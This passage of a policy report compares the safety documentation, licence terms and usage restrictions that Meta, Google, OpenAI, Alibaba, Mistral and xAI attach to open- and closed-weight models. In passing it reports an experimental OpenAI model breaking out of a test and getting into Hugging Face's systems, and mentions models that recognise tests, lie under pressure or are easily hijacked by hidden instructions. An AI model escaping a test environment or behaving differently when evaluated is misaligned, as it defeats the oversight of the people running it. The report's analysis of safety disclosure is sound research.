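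The card is also short because it relies on the longer Muse Spark report. The copy that Unsloth reproduces refers readers to that report for a description of the tests and methods. For example, the card gives Glimmer 52.3% and Gemma 54.0% on the test about human pathogens but omits the number of questions. The Muse Spark report puts it at 100, so the margin of error on each score could be as much as ten points either way, and the difference is too small to show which model did better. Because Glimmer's readers also benefit from the report, counting all of it as work for Muse Spark would understate Meta's safety work for Glimmer, just as charging the full cost of a shared filter to the flagship would.

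Muse Spark was also the first model in its family, so its report had to explain everything. Muse Spark Contemplating, the closed version in which several agents work on a problem together, is a better match for Glimmer in this respect, because both came after the main report and could build on it. The contents list in Meta's report on Contemplating ends at page 28, so Meta's reports on closed models can be more than four-fifths shorter when much of the groundwork is already done.

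Meta also assumed some results for Contemplating instead of measuring them. It judged that the model could carry out hacking tasks about as well as Muse Spark, partly because the chat interface didn't give users the tools for such work. Meta has therefore taken the shortcut of inferring a rating from an earlier model with both open and closed models. But the assumption is safer for Contemplating, because Meta controls which tools that model can use, whereas anyone who downloads Glimmer can connect it to any tools they like.

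Even in its shorter report on Contemplating, Meta published much more about safety than it did for Glimmer. The report's summary tables compare Contemplating with Muse Spark on 13 measures. Six concern safe behavior, and Contemplating did worse on three of them. The rate of safe answers to BioTIER's requests for help with biological weapons fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, the refusal rate for severe cyber misuse from 99.6% to 98.7%, and the score on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, from 89.1% to 82.5%. Glimmer's card has no such comparison with Muse Spark, so readers can't tell whether the smaller model refuses less often, lies more, or has inherited its teacher model's tendency to recognize tests.

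Capability could explain this difference, since it makes sense for Meta to write more about the more dangerous model. Contemplating was stronger than Muse Spark on most of the biology and chemistry tests, and Glimmer was weaker on all six in its card.

Meta's card for Glimmer lists the number of layers, the memory the model needs and its speed on three kinds of computer. Meta also measured how much accuracy the model loses when users compress it to fit on a home computer, and found an average loss of 0.2% to 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks. Many people who run Glimmer at home will use a compressed version, but the card doesn't report whether compression affects refusals or resistance to attacks. Meta already had the compressed models and the safety tests, so it could have checked this with fairly little extra work.

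### Muse Spark Open: a card first and a report later

Capability is a much weaker justification for any gap in safety disclosure with Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark. The table compares Meta's safety documents for its closed and open releases.

| Model | Access | Safety document | When Meta published it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | Full report | 20 days after launch | 157 numbered pages |
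| Muse Spark Contemplating | Closed | Follow-up report | Dated 3 June | Contents end at page 28 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Full report | Launch day, 9 July | Contents end at page 111 |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | Part of the model card | With the weights in August | Under 250 words and a table |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Model card, with a full report promised | Card on 15 October; no full report known by early December | – |

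Meta has three reports on closed models dated between 28 April and 9 July. It isn't known to have published one on an open model. On 15 October, Meta wrote that the full evaluation of Muse Spark Open would be "available soon". Seven weeks later it had apparently not appeared, which made the wait more than twice as long as the one for Muse Spark.

The Muse Spark report describes tests that staff ran before launch, and Meta needed the extra 20 days only to publish it. Meta may have done the same with Muse Spark Open. But a late report does more harm when the model is open, because Meta can no longer restrict the weights if an outside expert finds a mistake.

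Meta showed with the launch of Muse Spark 1.1 that it can finish a long report on time. The announcement of Muse Spark Open links to the one supporting document that was ready, a report on the methods behind the model's headline benchmarks, which cover skills such as coding and work as an agent. Meta explained on launch day how it had measured the model's usefulness, but left the full account of its safety for later.

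This is the best evidence in Meta's documents that it gives the safety of open models less attention, at least in public. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 belong to the same series and came out within months of each other, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the difference in documents. But Meta offered version 1.2 as a hosted model in August, before PyTorch announced the open weights. If Meta published no full report for that hosted release either, its reporting may have slipped after July for reasons unrelated to openness.

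Meta has set a fairly clear standard for the missing report. In April, it promised that its safety reports would cover its risk assessments, test results, reasons for deployment, and the shortcomings of its evaluations. In the Muse Spark report, it also promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different settings, and an open release clearly qualifies. The new report should therefore include a test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy and the full assessment of new kinds of biological weapons. Meta left both out in April on the grounds that nobody outside the company had the weights or direct access.

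### Where the open model has the better documents

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss is the clearest example of unusually good documentation for an open model. Published on the day of release, it describes how OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, how the result compared with rival open models, and what outside experts advised. One appendix lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it rejected. Listing the rejected ones is a particularly good sign, because a company can easily thank its reviewers without mentioning the advice it ignored.

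OpenAI ran fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss before release, but ran them on the hosted o4-mini only after release. METR, however, evaluated the hosted GPT-5 itself and reviewed only the testing method for gpt-oss.

OpenAI also gives a good reason for open models to have shorter documents. It calls the gpt-oss document a model card, rather than the "system card" it publishes for hosted models, because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss. A report on a hosted product also has to describe filters, standing instructions and monitoring. The Muse Spark report, for instance, gives many results twice, once for the model and once for the Meta AI assistant. An open model has no official assistant to test, so its developer can leave this material out without doing less work on the model.

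Good documentation is more important for open models because the people who deploy them choose the protections. Meta advises Glimmer's deployers to add their own protections and run their own tests. To choose those protections, a school or a small business needs to know how the unprotected model fails. Meta's staff can consult internal test results when they set the filters for a hosted model, but Glimmer's deployers have only what Meta published. An open model's safety documents therefore help deployers make it safer, in addition to helping outsiders hold the company to account, which is the main use of a closed model's documents.

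### Training-data summaries under European law

Companies choose most of what goes into a model card, so differences between cards partly reflect style. Training-data summaries are more uniform. The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union to publish one, using the same template for open and closed models. The Act exempts some open models from other documentation duties but not from this one, and Google published a summary for Gemma 4.

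The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary 53.6% for transparency, a C, and 48.6% for usefulness, a D+. Meta got full marks for consistency but only 44% for clarity and 46% for completeness. The section on synthetic data (training text generated by other AI models) was the weakest, with 16% for transparency and zero for usefulness. These grades deserve some caution because AIAL's notes on Muse Spark include the name of a Microsoft model, "MAI Image 2", which seems to be left over from another evaluation.

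AIAL also keeps a copy of Google's eight-page summary for Gemma 4, but isn't known to have graded it. In the template's section for listing large public datasets, Google names none and refers to educational, government, legal and research data. It gives much the same answer in the section for the most relevant websites it collected text from. AIAL marked Meta down heavily for its section on public datasets, and Google's is unlikely to do much better.

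The summaries also have similar dates. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April and last updated its summary on 8 July. Google put Gemma 4 on the European market in April and dated its first summary 31 July. AIAL notes that Meta seems to have had an earlier version, so Meta's first summary may have come out sooner. Where the law requires the same information about open and closed models, these two companies provide it late and rather vaguely for both. Much of the difference between Meta's safety documents comes from what Meta chooses to include.

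The summaries were designed mostly with copyright in mind, so a good grade from AIAL would not mean that a model is safe. But in its summary, Google discloses that it used its Gemini 3 models to generate some of Gemma 4's training data. This is a form of distillation, though the technical report on Gemma 4 names no teacher model. It matters for safety because Gemma may have learned some of its caution from Gemini, although Google doesn't describe what the generated data contained. Google's summary for its open model is still more informative on this question than Meta's summary for its closed model.

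Google is vaguer about filtering. It writes that its process "may" involve removing harmful content, giving pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples, and does not mention dangerous biology. Google may still have removed such material, but if it had done so for an open model, it would have had good reason to say so.

Two better-known ratings are less helpful because neither gives Google separate scores for Gemma and Gemini. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has generally scored one leading model per developer, and the AI Safety Index grades companies as a whole.

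### From documents to effort

A long report is better evidence of heavy testing than a short one is of light testing. In a hypothetical example, companies write full reports for 60% of the models they test heavily and 10% of those they test lightly, and publish only a card for the rest. For a reader who starts with even odds, a full report raises the probability of heavy testing to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, and a card lowers it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. The asymmetry is realistic because a company can easily run tests without writing them up, but can hardly fill 56 pages with results on catastrophic risk without running a lot of tests.

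Publicity also affects how much companies write. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs and the first that Meta had kept closed after years of open releases. A thorough report helped show that the new laboratory was serious. Glimmer was a small model for hobbyists and developers, who were more likely to ask whether it would run on their computers than about its safety. OpenAI also had an incentive to write a detailed card for gpt-oss, since critics were bound to ask whether publishing the weights was reckless.

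Even a short document shows what a company was willing to defend in public. On Gemma 4's model card, Google DeepMind published scores for 17 capability benchmarks but none for safety. Google may still have run safety tests, but it deserves little credit for tests whose scores it didn't publish.

Running a serious biology study can take months, but adding its results to a card takes a few days at most, and Meta already had the format, comparison scores and explanations from April. If Meta tested Glimmer's hacking ability or refusals thoroughly, it could have published the results with little effort. Some results are too sensitive to publish, such as a working method for getting around a safeguard, but refusal rates aren't, and Meta published them for Muse Spark. The most likely explanation for the missing results is that Meta did less of this testing on Glimmer, though an outsider can't be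 sure without seeing Meta's internal records.

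## Licences and usage policies as a substitute for safety work

A developer can also try to prevent misuse by forbidding it. Open models come with a licence, and some also have a list of prohibited uses. Lawyers can write these rules once and attach them to every later release, so they cost much less than retraining a model or commissioning a biology study. A company might therefore be tempted to rely on them and do less technical work. To judge whether that has happened, we need to know whether the rules restrain anyone and whether companies that drop them do more safety work.

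### How a licence restricts use

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise go to court to stop. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which covers open models released in 2025, gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the models. Users accept the conditions by clicking a button or by using a model. One condition is that they follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which prohibits terrorism, child exploitation, weapons development, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other uses.

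Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to models older than Gemma 4, Google may terminate the agreement if a user breaches it. The user must then delete every copy of the model and anything derived from it. If the user keeps using the model, Google can sue in Santa Clara County, California, for breach of contract or, if copyright protects the weights, for infringement.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, argues that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether the developer has anything to license. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Google tries to address this by requiring anyone who shares a Gemma model to include the same restrictions in their own agreement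 with the recipient. But if one person leaves the restrictions out, everyone who gets the model from that person may never have agreed to them.

### What it takes to enforce the rules

To enforce a ban, a developer has to detect the prohibited use, identify the user and reach that person in court. All three are much easier when the developer hosts the model. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with AI models on its Azure cloud. It got a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and two months later it named four of the people involved, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Because the abuse had passed through Microsoft's own service, the company could detect it and cut off access without waiting for a judgment.

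With a downloaded model, the developer may fail to notice a violation, identify the violator or sue. If it noticed 2% of serious violations, identified the violator in a quarter of those cases and could sue half of the people it identified, it would take one violator in 400 to court. These figures are invented, but even with much higher ones, most violators would not be sued. The threat of a lawsuit also adds little deterrence for someone planning a biological attack, who already risks a long prison sentence.

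Developers can make identification somewhat easier by controlling downloads. According to the software company Mixpeek, people must log in to Hugging Face and accept Meta's terms before they can download the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta can then learn which accounts downloaded the model, but it learns much less about people who get it from others, such as Unsloth, which distributes a converted version.

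In its older Gemma terms, Google reserves the right to restrict prohibited use "remotely or otherwise". It can restrict use of a model on its own servers, but not of a copy on an offline laptop.

### The terms on each model

| Model | Licence | Prohibited uses | Commercial restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | A binding list | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
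| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own | A binding list | No revenue or user limit |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | A short usage policy that asks users to obey the law | None |
| Phi | MIT | None in the licence | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | A binding list | Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement |

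Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use, change and sell the work for any purpose if they keep the legal notices. Apache also requires them to mark the files they have changed. The Open Source Initiative approves a licence only if it doesn't restrict fields of use, so an approved licence can't prohibit military work or any other use. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, making these the first Gemma models with an approved licence. To do so, it had to give up its whole list of prohibited uses.

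Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) banned illegal and malicious activities, as well as attempts to get around safety filters. Retraining Gemma 3 to stop refusing dangerous requests arguably broke the rule on filters, but Gemma 4's licence allows such retraining.

Google still has a prohibited-use policy for the Gemma 4 it hosts. A hobbyist, Dawid_M, asked what the rules allowed in a thread on Google's developer forum, *GEMMA API. Important question*, and was told that the policy applied because he was using Google's interface rather than his own copy of the weights. Google has therefore kept the ban where it can enforce it by cutting off a user's access.

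OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is two sentences long. In it, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and requires users to comply with applicable law, which they must already do.

Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, which Unsloth reproduces, similarly rules out illegal uses and any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms", although Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit any particular use. Meta also says the model isn't intended for people under 18 and makes deployers responsible for assessing the risks to younger users. The card mentions a usage policy too, but the weights are under plain Apache 2.0.

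Developers have long used model cards to give advice that the licence doesn't enforce. Stanford CRFM (2024), a research centre on large AI models, listed models without acceptable-use policies, several of them released under Apache 2.0 or MIT. In one model's card, the developer advised against using the model to interact with people "without further guardrails and user consent". A careful developer building on the model would find this advice useful, but ignoring it would not break the licence.

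### Clauses against misuse and clauses against competitors

Some of the strictest licence terms have little to do with safety. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, and it barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Companies above that threshold are more likely than smaller ones to compete with Meta, but no more likely to build a weapon. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta had probably studied its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model.

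The Muse Model License combines use restrictions with commercial terms. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the limit as $20 million a month, which would exempt many more companies. He explains that other developers of open models use such limits to get a share of hosting revenue.

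Meta will find the revenue clause much easier to enforce than the ban on misuse. Hosting firms advertise which models they offer, and they have registered addresses and money to pay damages, whereas someone using the model at home to write malware keeps it secret. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competitors to fare worse in court than clauses against misuse, but a large hosting firm may prefer signing an agreement to going to court.

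Meta could also use these agreements to make the model safer by requiring large hosts to filter requests, monitor accounts and report serious abuse. This would restore some of the protection that the model loses outside Meta's own service. Meta isn't known to have done this.

Meta dropped both kinds of clause for Muse Glimmer. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called Glimmer "markedly different from Llama" because it has no commercial restrictions. Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses, which would have broken the Llama 2 licence. Two months later, Meta attached both kinds of clause to the much larger Muse Spark Open. Either safety or revenue could explain the difference, as with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

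### Whether restrictions have stopped anyone

None of the four companies is known to have sued anyone for misusing a downloaded copy of one of its open models. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that users regularly broke AI developers' terms, but that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. Developers had at most suspended some accounts.

Even violations that are easy to find seem to have gone unpunished. Meta already required a label on products built with Llama and could find missing labels by visiting company websites, but Lambert writes that almost nobody complies with such requirements. Lambert describes the new Muse licence as unproven in court and expects Meta to pursue only egregious cases.

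The best-known test of Llama's ban on military use came in November 2024. Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta responded that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. Meta isn't known to have taken legal action, and a lawsuit against a foreign army's research institute would have had little chance of success.

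ChatBIT may not have been very useful, since the researchers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. But this violation was unusually easy to find because they had described their work in a published paper. A military laboratory that kept its work secret would have been much harder to catch.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. American defence firms had reason to wait for permission because they had contracts and reputations to protect. Meta still invites researchers, government agencies and others to write in if the Llama terms prohibit what they want to do, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The ban therefore affected organisations willing to ask for permission but did not stop the Chinese researchers from using the model.

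Restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify models and share them again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among nearly two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in violation of the original model's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into software projects and found that 35.5% of these moves removed restrictive clauses by relicensing the work permissively.

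Careful distributors keep the developer's terms. Unsloth's converted copy of Muse Spark Open, for example, still has the Muse Model License label. But the combined terms can be confusing. For one model it hosts, NVIDIA names its own trial terms and model licence as governing documents, then lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and Google's prohibited-use policy as additional information. A small company without a lawyer could easily misjudge which uses these documents allow. The studies measure what happens to the licence text, not how many people misuse the models. But someone who downloads a relabelled copy may not know that the developer prohibited any uses.

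### What the terms are good for

The strongest argument for usage policies is that they influence people who want to obey them. A bank's lawyers will read the licence before its engineers install a model, and a clear ban can stop a reckless project before it starts. Most businesses follow rules even when nobody checks, at least if breaking them would be embarrassing. A policy can therefore prevent some harm without a lawsuit, and enforcement records wouldn't show this effect.

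A licence can also help a developer get copies taken down. In March 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a tool for downloading them, and GitHub removed it. By then the weights were circulating through file-sharing networks. Takedowns don't always depend on the developer's terms. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on 4chan posts, even though the original developer had released the underlying model under an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict how a model is used.

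Licence terms also help determine who is liable when a model causes harm. Google's terms for older Gemma models make users "solely responsible" for the outputs. This protects Google more than the public, and a disclaimer doesn't normally bind an injured person who never agreed to it. Apache 2.0 and MIT also disclaim warranties and limit liability, so Google kept much of this protection when it changed Gemma's licence.

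Restrictive terms can hinder safety work. Researchers who test tamper resistance try to remove models' refusals, and a literal reading of Google's old ban on circumventing filters would cover this work. Google is unlikely to sue such researchers, but a cautious university might tell them to choose another model.

### Whether Google did more when it dropped the restrictions

If companies used restrictive terms in place of safety work, Google should have had to do more technical work on Gemma 4 to make up for the lost prohibitions. Its published record doesn't show this:

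| | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Gemma 4 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| List of prohibited uses | Yes | No |
| Tests of weapons-related knowledge | Described as showing low knowledge, without scores | No results in the model card |
| New guard model announced at launch | ShieldGemma 2, for images | None in the launch post |
| Published test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy | None known | None known |
| Content-safety results | Described as improved on earlier Gemma models | Described as improved on earlier Gemma models |

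The improvement in content safety may reflect extra work, but Google reported similar progress for Gemma 3 while the old terms were in force. Google disclosed less about weapons-related knowledge for the newer, more capable model, though it may have repeated the earlier tests without publishing the results. In its launch post, Google DeepMind described its usual infrastructure security but no new safeguard to replace the prohibitions.

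Google DeepMind presented the new licence as a convenience for developers, writing on Google's open-source blog that they could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google could hardly have checked how people used all of them, so it probably gave up little control by dropping the restrictions. This helps explain why Google didn't visibly replace them. It also means that Google had relied on rules it could barely enforce for its earlier models.

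Microsoft loosened its licence terms and did more safety work, the opposite of what the substitution theory predicts for a company that wants to save effort. It released Phi-2 in December 2023 for research only, then switched it to the MIT licence a month later. Phi-3 had the MIT licence from the start, and Microsoft put it through the break-fix cycle that made it much more cautious than Phi-2. This may be because Microsoft built Phi-2 as a research model and intended Phi-3 for use in products, which is a simpler explanation than technical work replacing legal restrictions.

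The other models don't suggest a trade-off between licence restrictions and safety work either. OpenAI put almost no restrictions on gpt-oss and ran the most demanding public test of any open model discussed here. Meta put the tightest terms on Muse Spark Open and also gave it extra safety training, while Glimmer got a permissive licence and much less testing. With so few models, the pattern could be a coincidence. But Meta seems to have applied both strict terms and extra safety work to the model it had most reason to protect, whether for safety or for revenue.

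## Alibaba, Mistral and xAI

Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and xAI in the United States also publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes and hosts the strongest itself. Mistral has published models close to its best. xAI has published flagship models after replacing them with newer ones.

### Alibaba: open Qwen models and a filter to go with them

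Alibaba's open Qwen models range from versions that fit on a phone to versions that need a server. The company has kept its strongest line, the Max models, on its own cloud. Qwen3-Max, launched in September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given a commercial reason for the open releases, which is that people need more cloud computing as they build more applications on Qwen.

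Alibaba's licences restrict little. It released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. Some earlier models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, used Alibaba's own licence, which required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Like Meta's limit of 700 million, that clause was aimed more at competitors than at misuse.

In autumn 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, also under Apache 2.0. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions. One classifies a whole prompt or answer. The other checks an answer token by token as the main model produces it, so a deployer can cut off a harmful answer before it is complete. Both come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Unlike OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, the smallest could run alongside another model on a phone.

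Most guard models label a text safe or unsafe, but Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text that is harmful in some settings and acceptable in others. To find such text, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half. It then ran each pair on the other half and marked texts as controversial when the two models disagreed. A deployer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), so a school and a crime-fiction site could use the same guard model.

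The team had trouble collecting harmful answers for training because models with safety training rarely wrote them. The team got these answers from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which have had no safety training. Anyone can download that base model too.

On seven English collections of prompts, the team reports an average F1 score of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard. However, Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever mode scored higher on each collection. With a single mode throughout, it averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. Picking the mode is reasonable for a deployer who knows how strict its own rules are, but the competitors' scores did not benefit from such a choice. Qwen3Guard's lead is more solid on answers, where the 4-billion-parameter version averages 83.6 in strict mode alone and the best competitor averages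 79.9.

Qwen3Guard's clearest advantage is in languages other than English. The table gives F1 scores for classifying answers, as listed in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a competing guard.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average over all languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion (strict) | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| NemoGuard, 8 billion | 76.9 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
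| WildGuard, 7 billion | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 53.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

WildGuard scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, while Qwen3Guard's score drops by less than one point. This consistency contributes to the safety of open models, which people use all over the world. Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages, but the team translated its examples into only 15 additional ones. For most of the others, the guard presumably relies on the underlying Qwen3 model's earlier training.

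### Whether Qwen3Guard stands in for dangerous-capability tests

A guard model can't show how much information about pathogens another model contains, or what that model could do after an attacker retrained it. Qwen3Guard's safety policy has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons. It puts instructions for making weapons under violence, and hacking under non-violent illegal acts.

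Qwen3Guard can indirectly make a model's weights safer. The Qwen Team used it to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and reports that the model became much safer while staying about as helpful. But this training teaches the model to refuse, and refusals are the easiest protection to remove.

The Qwen Team's 2024 report on Qwen2 also gave rates of harmful answers about illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. Alibaba may well test for dangerous capabilities too, but some of the most useful public figures come from its competitors. In OpenAI's 2025 study, Qwen3 Thinking outscored even the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on the long biorisk questions, so it must have answered most of them without any retraining. In Meta's tests a year later, Qwen3.6-27B scored below the largest Gemma 4 on all six measures of biology and chemistry. Neither company tested any of Alibaba's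 closed Max models alongside these, so the results can't show whether the closed models are safer.

Models that refuse fewer requests have some benefits. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in summer 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

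### What Chinese law asks of Alibaba

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers must keep banned content out of their services' answers and act against users who break the law. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

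The duties apply only to developers that offer a service to the Chinese public. Alibaba has to meet them for its own chatbot, but not for a copy of Qwen that somebody runs in Brazil. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded Qwen weights has to meet them itself. The 2024 standard also required such companies to use a registered base model, which gave Alibaba a reason to prepare its open models for the same tests.

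This pressure mostly leads to work on content. The risks listed in the standard include subversion, discrimination and privacy violations, and Qwen3Guard has a category for false information about government actions and historical events. A model could pass all of these tests and still give someone a lot of help with growing a virus.

### Mistral: open models close to the commercial ones

Mistral's open and closed lines are harder to tell apart. In 2025 it sold Medium 3 only as a hosted model. It later published the weights of Medium 3.5, which it calls "frontier-class", under a modified MIT licence, as quoted in *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has open weights under Apache 2.0.

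When a company sells access to a model that anyone can also download, paying customers and downloaders get the same safety training, so any difference in safety comes from what the company runs on its servers. Mistral has offered customers a moderation service since November 2024 and uses the same classifier in its own chat assistant. Its API also has a setting, off by default, that adds a short safety instruction to each prompt. A customer that uses neither gets something close to the downloadable model.

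Mistral's first open models had very little protection. In the model card for the Mistral 7B chat model, the company warned that it had no moderation mechanism and presented it as a quick demonstration. Mistral 7B refused hardly any harmful prompts in Microsoft's tests. When Mistral announced the model in 2023, it argued that a community working on open models was the surest way to fight censorship and bias. That argument favors letting outsiders decide what a model should refuse, which would explain why Mistral left so much of the safety work to them.

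Mistral's models also did poorly in a later outside test. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security software, reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, produced unsafe content in response to 68% of its harmful prompts. Mistral had published the weights of both, so this result can't show whether its closed models do better.

Mistral's licences have mainly protected revenue. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research only, and businesses had to buy a separate licence. It dropped that requirement for Large 3. Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence, so a business considering the model would need to check what Mistral changed.

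### Mistral's commitments under the European code

In 2025, Mistral signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), calls on signatories to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks and report to the EU's AI Office. It also calls for safeguards that hold up against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. A company that took this seriously would have to test an open model much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

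The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mistral's smaller open models are unlikely to qualify. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to test publicly how well any signatory complied.

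The code's signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this helps to manage the risk, so Mistral could comply fully without the public seeing much of either. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, but Mistral was not among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published frameworks in 2025. A framework that Mistral shares only with regulators may be good, but someone deciding whether to build on Medium 3.5 can't consult it.

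### xAI: publishing a flagship after replacing it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now uses the name SpaceXAI. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, the licence shown on the page for xAIOrg's *Update README.md* (2024). In August 2025 it published Grok 2, about a year after that model's launch. Musk calls it Grok 2.5 and described it as the company's best model of 2024, as reported by Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*.

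Musk also promised to open-source Grok 3 within about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026 by posting only "Yes". About a year after the promise, Reddit users were still asking where the weights were, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a brief summary of their discussion.

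SpaceXAI open-sourced the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, in July 2026. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that users had just discovered the tool could upload entire folders to the company's servers, including one person's password database. Outsiders can now inspect the tool's code, but not the model it uses.

According to TechBriefly, xAI's pattern is to release the previous generation openly once the new one is stable. This ties release to the product cycle and loses xAI little revenue, since few customers will pay for a model with a better successor. Waiting also reduces marginal risk, because other developers' open models will usually have overtaken a year-old flagship. xAI could therefore argue that Grok 2 needed less testing than a current model would.

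The delay also gave xAI a year of evidence about how people misused Grok 2. xAI could have used that evidence to retrain the model before publishing it, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, says the weights are from a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024".

The main risk of this approach is that the released models have old safety training. On 20 August 2025, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and were easy to hijack with hidden instructions. Within days, it published the weights of Grok 2. The card doesn't specify which generations had these faults, and Grok 2 was far less capable than Grok 4. Even so, xAI didn't explain why it was acceptable to release an older model just after telling the public that its older models were less safe.

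### The documents for open and closed Grok models

| | Grok 2 (open) | Grok 4 (closed) | Grok 4.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of model card | With the weights, August 2025 | Six weeks after launch | Five days after launch |
| Virology test | No result | 60% to 71% | 65.5% |
| Hacking test | No result | 43% on Cybench | 80.4% on CyberGym |
| Harmful requests answered under jailbreak | No result | 0% to 1% | 0.73% |
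| Test on a maliciously retrained copy | No result | No result | No result |

Grok 2's model card consists of installation instructions and contains no safety results. According to the instructions, the download has 42 files and takes up about 500 gigabytes, the model needs eight graphics processors, and users should retry if the download fails.

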